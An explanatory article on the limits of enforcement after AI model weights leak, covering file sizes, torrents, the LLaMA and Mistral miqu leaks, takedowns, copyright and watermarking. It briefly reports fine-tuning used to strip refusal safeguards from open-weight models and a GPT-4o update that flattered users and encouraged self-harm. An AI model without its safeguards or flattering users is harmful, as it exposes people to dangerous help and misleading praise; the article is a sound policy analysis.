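# Leaked AI model weights and the limits of enforcement after release

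## What model weights are and why copies cannot be recalled

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers store them as ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can copy them for somebody else, and anyone who also has a suitable machine can run the model. In two well-known cases, Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have argued since about what anyone can do after a leak, or after a deliberate release that someone regrets. They also disagree about whether rules should instead apply earlier, to developers, chips, computing services and networks.

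Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, describes a scale of access. The scale starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, followed by models that people use through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's machines. These models are all closed, because the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open-weight models do not meet the stricter definition of "open source", because their developers withhold the training code and data.

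Some developers use a gated release, in which only approved applicants receive the files. Meta released LLaMA to researchers this way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites that release as evidence that limits on who may download weights are hard to enforce, so gated weights may effectively be public.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. It produces a derivative model, stored in its own file with its own weights. People fine-tune models to handle a minority language, to draft legal documents, or to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of open-weight text models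 tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### The cost of a copy

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters (another word for the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models, the smallest with 6.7 billion parameters and the largest with 65.2 billion. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up about 13 gigabytes (GB) and the largest about 130 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

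Quantisation shrinks the file further by storing each weight with fewer bits. The model loses some quality because each weight is rounded to a coarser scale, with only 16 possible values at four bits compared with 65,536 at 16 bits. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the largest LLaMA model drops to about 33 GB and the smallest to about 3.4 GB. A smaller file is easier to move and also easier to run, because the weights normally have to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. According to *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025), four-bit storage lets a 70-billion-parameter Llama model run on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

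The rule gives the right size for a real file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models, the larger with 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stores about 114.7 billion of these at 4.25 bits each, which takes 60.9 GB. (The extra quarter of a bit stores a scaling factor shared by each block of 32 weights.) If the remaining 2.1 billion take two bytes each, they add 4.2 GB, for a total of about 65 GB. The card lists 60.8 gibibytes, a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte, which is also about 65 GB.

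Training a model takes far more computing power and time than copying its weights. Touvron and colleagues used 2,048 GPUs for about 21 days to train their largest model, a little over a million GPU-hours. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download the weights in under three hours, or the four-bit version in about 45 minutes. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which the same connection can download in an hour and a half.

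Large files often travel by torrent. The person sharing the file divides it into small pieces and publishes a short description of them, which can be a single line of text. Each downloader's computer fetches pieces from others and passes on the pieces it already has, so a popular file gains sources as it spreads. *A Survey of Peer-to-Peer Content Distribution Technologies* (Androutsellis-Theotokis and Spinellis) defines peer-to-peer systems, which include torrents, by this direct exchange without a central server. A developer or a court therefore cannot stop the sharing by switching off one machine.

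### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sees every request and can act on it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the developer's main powers: updating safety filters, watching for misuse, cutting off a user, and shutting the model down. Once outsiders have the files, the developer has none of these powers over their copies.

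Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which removed the fault for everyone because all users reached the model through OpenAI's servers. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. When OpenAI released that model, it warned that attackers could fine-tune it and that the company would be unable to add protections or "revoke access". Unintended flaws can also persist, because a developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone install it. Companies that have built the old version into their products keep its flaws.

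A few technical schemes would let a developer hand over part of a model and keep some control. The developer could keep some layers on its own server, tie the weights to particular secure hardware, or encrypt them so that users need its help with each input. Casper and colleagues are doubtful about all of these schemes because attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, few people own the special hardware, and the encryption methods can so far handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth of what a useful language model has. The schemes are also alternatives to publishing the weights, so they do nothing about a complete copy that is already out.

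### Recall and reduced availability

Bengio and colleagues write that after public release "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", but they do not conclude that removal is pointless. When a hosting platform (a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub where people download models or code) takes a model down, it significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers. More determined people find a copy posted elsewhere or already have one.

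Recalling a model means getting every copy out of use, which is a different goal from making copies scarce. Suppose that 1,000 people hold independent copies of a model, and that enforcers remove each copy with probability 0.99. On average, ten copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The recall therefore almost certainly fails, even though about 99% of the copies are gone and the model is much harder for a newcomer to find. To have an even chance of removing every copy, enforcers would need a success rate of 99.93% per copy.

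Real copies are not independent. If 900 of the thousand sit on one platform, a single decision there removes all 900, while a copy on an unplugged drive in a drawer will almost certainly survive. The remaining copies can also multiply. If each yields one more every week, ten become 1,280 in seven weeks, so a campaign that stops after one round may achieve little. Over time, the result depends on whether people remove copies faster than others make them. The benefit of scarcity also depends on the harm, particularly on whether it takes many casual users or one determined user.

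### Where enforcement can act

A government, a court or the developer can intervene at several points between a model's training and its use.

| Point | What an enforcer can do there | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require testing or security before release, or forbid release | Copies already outside; developers in other countries |
| Approved recipient | Impose contract terms, mark each copy so as to trace a leak, sue | Files the recipient has already passed on |
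| Hosting platform | Send a takedown notice (a formal demand for removal, usually under US copyright law); ban a model under the site's own rules | Torrents, private disks, uncooperative sites abroad |
| Network | Block download sites; make internet providers identify uploaders | Encrypted traffic, drives that people exchange by hand |
| User | Prohibit possession or particular uses, and prosecute | Private use that nobody sees |
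| Hardware | Restrict chip sales; make cloud companies check their customers | Models small enough for machines people already own |

Enforcement depends heavily on who can see that a copy exists. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run open models: their own machines, general cloud services that rent out computers, and dedicated services that run a chosen model for the customer. The dedicated services know which models they are running, so a developer can ask them to help watch for misuse, but nobody monitors a private machine by default.

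Hosting platforms may not recognise copies of leaked weights among their files. A quantised or fine-tuned copy differs from the original in nearly every byte, so a search for identical files misses it. Researchers have methods for inferring from the weights alone that one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform like Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons. The methods also do not yet handle models made by merging several others. Platforms already struggle to find models that break their own content rules.

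Legal terms only weakly constrain what users do with a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta's licence prohibited military use but did not prevent the alleged use of its models for Chinese military purposes. Such weaknesses help explain the interest in intervening earlier in the supply chain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

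### The darknet paper

The general argument is older than language models. In 2002 four Microsoft researchers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, asked whether anyone could stop people from sharing copied music, films and software. By "darknet" they meant all the networks and technologies that people use for such sharing, down to discs that friends pass around, and not the hidden websites that the word now suggests. They began from three premises:

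1. Whenever a work reaches a mass audience, at least a few users will end up with a version they can copy.
2. People who are able to copy something they find interesting will go ahead and copy it.
3. High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

If these premises hold, copy protection has to stop every user, because one person who breaks it can supply everyone else. Freedom to Tinker's blog post *DarkNet* (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" and notes that independent security experts had held the view for years. The post also objects to the name "darknet" because the same tools carry lawful and unlawful files, so an attempt to ban them tends to hit ordinary networking too. Open weights satisfy the first premise more easily than songs did, since there is no protection to break and anyone who can run the model on their own machine already has all the weights.

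Biddle and colleagues accepted that some enforcement against file sharing had worked. Sharing needs a way to add new files, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a way to search and somewhere to store copies, and most attempts to fight it target one of these. Threatening letters to universities and companies soon cleared early music collections off their central servers. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them. Courts went after the index, and as it shrank the users left. Napster's successor, Gnutella, had no central index, but a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files because most people downloaded without sharing, and those few suppliers made good targets.

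"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that if the law closed the global indexes, people would go back to sharing music among friends, with bigger disks and faster connections than the tape-swappers of the 1980s had. These circles would be very hard to police, but they would also be less convenient, and weak copy protection would be highly effective where they stayed isolated from one another. Closing the indexes would therefore make copies harder to get without recalling those already made.

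The comparison with weights is imperfect in two ways. Any home computer could play a song, whereas the largest models need hardware that few people own. The paper also excludes military, industrial and personal secrets because their owners do not distribute them widely. Weights that a thief steals from a closed developer and keeps would fall into that category, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. A gated release is harder to classify because the developer has not published the weights but has sent them to many people, any one of whom could start a torrent.

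## Meta's LLaMA: the March 2023 leak and the attempt to remove it

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, and invited people to apply for the weights. Anyone could have the code that runs the models, but Meta promised to judge each request for the weights separately, whether it came from a university, a government body, a civil society group or an industrial laboratory. Successful applicants accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said the licence would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Less than two weeks later, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* repeated that phrase and reported that anyone could now download the weights.

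People had good reason to want the LLaMA weights. Touvron and colleagues had reported that the 13-billion-parameter model outscored OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. Until then, most people who wanted a model of that quality had to pay OpenAI to use one through its API. Meta's 13-billion-parameter model fitted in a file of about 26 GB.

### The torrent and the download link

The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous image board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to Friday 3 March, as does CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. But Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, and attributes it to a user called "llamanon" in a thread about role-playing chatbots. Time zones don't explain the gap, because it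 was still Thursday in Europe and America then. Perhaps the magazine gave the time of the first post, while the other two gave the day the link spread.

Someone then opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files that any user can submit, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA's code. Titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", it proposed adding the torrent link next to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. Visitors could read the pull request whether or not Meta accepted it, so they could now find the torrent through the company's official page.

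Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official release and told The Verge that they matched. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak. The best evidence about it comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes on GitHub as "shawwn". In the transcript of an interview with The Verge (2023), Presser describes starting the torrent and seeing that it would take more than 16 hours. Rather than wait, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. It was the personal link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it with the weights by accident.

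Presser announced the find on Twitter and put a short download script on a GitHub page, *llama-dl*, along with some timings. The figures from the two accounts vary a good deal with the connection:

| Route | Speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as Presser first tried it | 4 MB per second at most | More than 16 hours |
| Torrent on 4 March | 11 MB per second | About 6 hours |
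| Presser's script, timed on a server in Chicago | 40 MB per second | 98 minutes |
| Meta's link, as Presser first used it | 220 MB per second | About 18 minutes |

The whole set was 235 GB in the decimal units used above, or 219 GB in the binary units computers usually use.

Meta shut off the link within about two hours of Presser's announcement, which it could do because the fast downloads came from its own servers. But Presser already had a full copy, and uploaded it to Cloudflare's storage service in 90 minutes. Cloud companies usually charge for every gigabyte that leaves their machines, which makes it very expensive to give away a download of this size, but Cloudflare's service charged nothing for outgoing data. Presser then pointed the script at the new copy. The announcement had over 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and Presser guessed that thousands of people had got the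 weights this way.

Presser also thought that Meta could easily identify the leaker by comparing the link with its list of approved applicants. Analytics India Magazine noticed the same identifier, but saw no sign in the first few days that Meta had acted on it. Finding the leaker would have given Meta somebody to sue and might have deterred future leakers, but it would not have recovered any of the files.

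### Requests to Hugging Face and GitHub

Meta had more success with the platforms, at least at first. On 4 March somebody opened another pull request on Meta's GitHub page, this time to add links to copies on Hugging Face. Two days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, which it did. Hugging Face handled at least one request publicly. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero posted Meta's complaint on the upload's discussion page and asked both the uploader and Meta to respond there, "for accountability and transparency". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

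Presser's script stayed up for another two weeks. Then Meta (2023), through a firm called OpSec Online, sent GitHub a takedown notice dated 20 March. It concerned one repository (a project's collection of files), which contained Presser's commentary and the script. The script fetched the weights from elsewhere, so the repository itself held none. The complaint still covered it, because OpSec accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property.

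Many users had forked the repository, meaning they had copied it to their own GitHub accounts. OpSec wrote that it had reviewed a representative number of these forks and believed that all or most of them infringed too. Because of this allegation, and because the network of copies was larger than 100, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. But the repositories only gave directions to files stored elsewhere, and the torrent kept running.

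Even this did not last. US law lets a user answer a takedown notice with a counter-notice, a formal statement that the removal was a mistake. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains what follows: GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the material, unless the copyright owner has gone to court in the meantime. (The DMCA is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law behind most takedown notices.)

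In early 2024, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised reporting by Kali Hays of Business Insider that the affected user had filed a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. A counter-notice about LLaMA dated 31 March 2023 circulates online, but it is a draft with blanks for the sender's name and address, so it is not evidence of what GitHub received.

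### Whether anyone owns the weights

Meta chose not to sue, which left open whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights. A takedown notice under the DMCA depends on such a copyright.

US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not facts, ideas or methods. The unsigned draft applies this rule to LLaMA in four steps, some weaker than others. It first describes most of the training data as public domain. That is wrong, because text that anyone can read online is usually still under copyright. The training data included Books3, a large collection of books, many of them copyrighted, that Presser had compiled. Even if the description were right, it would not settle much, since an author can own a new work made from existing material.

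The draft then argues that a model learns facts and ideas, which nobody can own. It also invokes the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover an expression if there are only one or a few ways to express the idea. The doctrine fits weights badly because many different sets of weights can express the same thing. A developer who trains the same model twice from different random starting points gets two quite different sets of numbers that behave much alike.

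The last step is much stronger, because an algorithm set the weights and their purpose is to make a machine work. No one at Meta chose any of the 65 billion numbers in the largest model, or could say what most of them do.

Copyright protects computer programs, which are also functional, including the compiled versions that only a machine reads. A developer could argue that it should protect weights too, but a compiled program is a translation of code that somebody wrote, whereas weights don't translate anything that Meta's engineers wrote. A developer could also argue that people chose the training data, the design of the network and the settings. Those choices took skill, but they look more like a recipe than a text, and copyright does not cover what comes out of following a recipe.

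Courts have come close to deciding whether Meta has rights in LLaMA's weights in only one case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued over Meta's use of their books. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of their claims was that the LLaMA model was a "derivative work", an adaptation of the books that the authors would have a right to control. The judge called this "nonsensical", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted that November, and saw no way to understand the models as an adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. The ruling concerned the authors' rights and did not decide whether Meta has any, but it does make one argument for Meta's rights harder to make. If the weights don't carry over the expression in the books, a developer has to point to some other human expression in them, and it isn't obvious what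 that would be.

Meta's position also looked awkward in public. Copyhype (2024) quotes Business Insider's complaint that Meta claimed broad protection for Llama a few months before telling the US Copyright Office that training on other people's work was fair use. The two positions are consistent, because what a company may copy into a model and what it owns afterwards are separate legal questions, but Meta would have had to argue both at once.

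This may be why Meta dropped the matter, though it has not explained why. A lawsuit over a small script would have risked a ruling that nobody owns weights, which would have weakened every later takedown notice. Without such a ruling, notices still work on platforms that prefer to remove material before examining the claim, as long as the user doesn't object. Contract law is no substitute, because Meta's licence bound only the applicants who had accepted it, not people who found the torrent.

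### From rented servers to laptops

In the first week, hardware seemed likely to limit the damage. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using the model, since most people could not run the largest version. People had assumed that this version needed eight A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost thousands of dollars each. Presser's page quotes a user who got it running by quantising the weights to eight bits, on a single 80 GB A100 rented for $1.50 an hour.

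Early users also thought LLaMA was bad. Presser traced much of this to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to discourage the model from repeating itself. On 7 March Presser pointed users to a corrected version and compared the results with GPT-3, so within days of the leak outsiders were repairing the model as well as copying it.

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a free program written mainly to run LLaMA on a MacBook with four-bit quantisation. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, reported running the smallest model on a laptop that same night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. The larger model's quantised file took up just under 8 GB. Willison had expected to wait a few more years for this. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the smallest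 model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, at about ten seconds per token (a token is a word or part of one). A day later Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Unlike the laptop, neither device was of much practical use, since a paragraph of 100 tokens would take 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 on the phone.

Biderman's point was about the largest model, and it remained true of that model for longer. But the smaller models were good enough for many purposes, and hardware was no longer a barrier to running them a week after the torrent appeared.

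LLaMA as Meta released it continued text rather than answering questions, so using it took some practice. Presser expected somebody to turn it into a ChatGPT-like assistant within two years at most. A week later, on 13 March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used an OpenAI model to write the training examples and put the total cost at under $600, most of it OpenAI's fee. Other derivative models soon followed, and The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI and plans to keep* names Vicuna and OpenAssistant among them.

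Some of this would have happened without the leak. Stanford behaved like an approved user throughout. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) reports that the team announced Alpaca but held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The leak let a large number of people take part without asking permission. It gave them weights to run on programs like llama.cpp, which would otherwise have been of little interest to them.

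Hugging Face's removals did not keep LLaMA off the platform either. Users converted the weights to the format that Hugging Face's software reads and uploaded them again. One set, under the account "huggyllama", carried a note asking people to use it only if Meta had already approved them, and relied on their honesty. Users have also re-uploaded Meta's later models, which likewise require people to fill in a form. On the platform's forum, a user who signed as Ricardo complained of being refused Llama 2 with no reason and no way to appeal. Another user recommended a company's copies, which required no approval and whose content was "basically the same".

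### Misuse that people documented and misuse that they feared

Immediately after the news broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Willison, who was delighted to run the model on his laptop, listed romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation as real dangers. He noted that companies like OpenAI had until then been able to place at least weak limits on how people used such models.

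Little is recorded about what people actually did with the leaked model. Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), collected the available evidence in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They found that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that Stanford had taken its public demonstration of Alpaca offline soon after launch because it gave false information and troubling answers. The rest of their evidence came from tests. LLaMA would write a note in which someone's son asked for money to get out of trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do, and it would answer requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. These tests showed that the model had few safeguards, but they did not identify anyone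 it had harmed.

The clearest early case of abuse may have had nothing to do with the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected the 13-billion-parameter model to the chat service Discord, where people prompted it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega called his copy a legitimate download. If so, Meta's approval process had let through the use it was supposed to prevent. The Chinese military use of Meta's models, mentioned above, came to light only in 2024. Nover's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of the Llama models. By then Meta was publishing Llama models openly, so this case is evidence about open release and offers little about the leak.

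In the first week after the leak, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan told The Verge that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count student cheating or error-filled journalism as malicious. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had earlier worked on spam filters and whose company Together was building open models, suggested a reason to VentureBeat: spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Prakash had a commercial interest in saying so, but his argument was plausible for spam in 2023. It is less plausible for scams that depend on a long personal conversation.

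The senators had good reason to look for worse harm, and their not finding any is some evidence that it didn't happen. But people could run LLaMA on private machines without leaving a public record, and fraudulent messages aren't labeled with the model that wrote them. The evidence rules out a conspicuous disaster in those months, but not a modest amount of fraud that nobody traced to LLaMA.

Presser defended spreading the weights on narrow grounds. When asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, Presser answered "No, but we're not there yet", and acknowledged that models might become dangerous within the next ten years. This defence rests on a judgement about one model's abilities in 2023, and it would not justify spreading the weights of a more capable model.

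### Meta's defence and the senators' letter

Meta did not apologise for the leak. A spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the release strategy still let the company "balance responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

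Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because ordinary people still found the model hard to get, while malicious people who went looking for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA* similarly observes that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms and others would not. Biderman worried more that companies would lose trust and share less of their work if people ignored the conditions for using it.

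On the Monday after the leak, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that nobody knew what these models could do, so each additional one in circulation was another gamble. For that reason, he wrote, policy discussions were moving towards control of the models' spread and of "the computers on which these models are trained". Meta sent its first requests to Hugging Face the same day, and the notice to GitHub followed two weeks later, so the interest in controlling computers predated the failure of the takedowns.

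Blumenthal and Hawley's letter of 6 June is less hostile to open models than its reputation suggests. They agreed that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few firms could stifle competition. But they criticised Meta for a lack of care, writing that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days, "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known it would. They thought Meta had apparently not assessed that risk in any meaningful way, and they compared its sparse documentation with the fuller material OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

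The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Several concerned the decision to release, including how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop them from passing the weights on, and whom it had consulted. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines, and whether it had any rule for when a model is too capable or too large to publish. Other questions covered safeguards in training, policy changes since the leak, and Meta's use of its customers' data.

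Only one of the nine dealt with the copies already out. In it, the senators asked what Meta had done to limit the damage and track the model's use, and requested any takedown notices. They did not ask Meta to get the model back. They assumed that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors", and used that as a reason for more caution before release. This supports asking developers to plan for a leak, but it isn't enough by itself to determine which models are dangerous enough to withhold.

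VentureBeat gathered several objections to the senators' letter. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not regard LLaMA's release as an unacceptable risk, since the models were smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. He thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw an implied threat in the letter and expected lawmakers to regulate open models without passing a law, by putting pressure on the platforms that carry them. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, asked what the senators proposed to do about the United Arab Emirates, where a government-backed institute had just published a better model than Meta's.

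Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to open science.

### The release of Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. This time the licence permitted many commercial uses but included a list of prohibited ones. Meta no longer reserved the weights for researchers, but it kept a form, and in its *Hugging Face* guide it still tells users to fill in their details and review the licence.

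There is a case that the leak caused this. Within a few weeks, outsiders had corrected LLaMA's settings, shrunk it to fit on a laptop and turned it into a chatbot, all at no cost to Meta. The Decoder credits the "half-published, half-leaked" model with starting an open-source movement. When Zuckerberg defended openness that June, one stated reason was that feedback from outsiders would improve Meta's technology, as the company had just seen on a large scale.

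Meta was already moving toward open release before the leak. It had announced LLaMA as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI, and said that it had shared earlier language models in the same way. Zuckerberg also gave reasons for openness that were unrelated to the leak. He said that Meta wanted many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, and that existing models were still too limited to be very dangerous. In June Meta had not yet made a final decision about its next model, though Zuckerberg said it was mainly discussing how to release it. The March leak on 4chan had not exposed the weights of Llama 2, which was a new model, so Meta could have kept them on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

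The leak came before the open release and, on this evidence, probably made the release easier to argue for inside Meta, but there is no sign that it forced the decision. It did not have the effect Biderman feared, at least on Meta. The order of events alone does not prove that leaks compel companies to open their models.

In June 2023, Zuckerberg said that people widely respected LLaMA's ban on commercial use. This was the owner's own assessment, but it fits with what others wrote at the time. Willison had warned readers in March that they might not be able to build a legal product on the leaked files, and Presser had told anyone planning to charge for access to expect Meta's lawyers. Businesses are easy to identify and have something to lose, so the licence seems to have kept LLaMA out of many commercial products, even though hobbyists ran it freely and Meta could not recall the leaked copies.

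The leaked model was soon out of date. Willison had predicted on 11 March that, unless Meta relaxed the terms, LLaMA would be more a proof of concept than a model people kept building on. By early June, three months after the leak, Manning and Falcon both rated the 40-billion-parameter Emirati model, also named Falcon, above LLaMA. Manning concluded that withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference to the spread of language models. Llama 2 followed six weeks later, trained on 40% more data and able to handle texts twice as long. In April 2024 Zuckerberg described the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, as nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. In 2026 Meta published a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone pass the model on and so leaves nothing to leak. Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on the old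 Llama terms.

By the summer of 2023, few people had any reason to look for the leaked files, because better models were easier to get. Those models could also do the things that had worried people about LLaMA, and do them better. Even if Meta had removed every copy in March, the public would have gone without a model of that quality for only about three months.

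## Mistral's miqu: the January 2024 leak of a watermarked model

Nearly eleven months after the LLaMA torrent appeared on 4chan, somebody posted a link there to an unreleased model from Mistral. The Paris company had made its name by publishing the weights of small, capable models, but it sold access to its best one, Mistral Medium, only through an API. Meta had sent takedown requests within days of the LLaMA leak, but Mistral's chief executive responded to this one with a joke.

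### The upload and the guesses about its origin

The history of miqudev's Hugging Face page *miqu-1-70b* begins on 26 January 2024. VentureBeat dates the files to about 28 January and reports that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly miqudev, linked to them that day. miqudev offered three versions, quantised to roughly two, four and five bits per weight, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. The page had no licence and did not describe how the model was trained. On Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* page, miqudev called the model the first in a "potential series" and told users to write prompts in Mistral's format.

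That format was the main clue. Users on the model's discussion page wondered whether someone had stitched it together from existing models. Another theory held that it was a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, but one user rejected this because the file had no router. Others noticed that the model wrote much like Mistral Medium, and asked who else had recently released anything in Mistral's format. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, suggested that "miqu" might be short for "MIstral QUantized".

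The model attracted attention because of its test scores. TechBriefly (2024) reproduces a post by a user, N8 Programs, who had run it on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. It scored 83.5, which N8 Programs ranked above Mistral Medium and every other language model except GPT-4. N8 Programs added that EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but a single model can do unusually well on one test even when scores correlate across many models. On MMLU, a converted copy of miqu got about 75%, against the 86% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* summarizes the early results more modestly, reporting that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most tests.

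On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had passed on a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

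Some people had suspected Mistral of leaking the model deliberately, since the company had released Mixtral by posting a torrent. Mensch's account contradicts this, but he also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may not have guarded it closely.

### Tracing a leak through the weights

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden pattern that the owner can later detect. The same mark in every copy lets the owner show that a suspicious model is its own, while a different mark in each customer's copy also lets it tell whose copy leaked. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks and argue that a company with many licensees needs to be able to trace a leaked copy to its licensee, because proof of ownership doesn't identify the leaker.

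The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes watermarks that change a model's weights without changing its output. For instance, an owner can reorder the units in one layer and adjust the next layer to match. Eight units can be arranged in 40,320 orders, enough to give each of 40,000 customers a different mark. But a leaker can destroy the mark by shuffling the units again. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes giving each user a unique key and reading the mark from invariants, quantities that stay the same under such changes.

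Liu and colleagues designed their scheme for mixture-of-experts models. The owner gives each licensee a code of, say, 16 symbols with four possible values each. For every value at every position, the owner trains one small adjustment to the weights, 64 in all. These can be combined into 4^16 codes, or about 4.3 billion. To prepare a licensee's copy, the owner adds the 16 adjustments for its code, with no further training. The adjustments have little effect on ordinary prompts. But each position has a secret trigger phrase, and when the owner enters it, the router's choice of experts reveals the symbol at that position.

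In simulations with up to 10,000 licensees, this method identified the right one every time, provided the owner had the leaked weights. When the owner could only send prompts to a suspicious service and read its replies, the method recovered 234 of 240 codes in full. The mark survived four-bit quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning.

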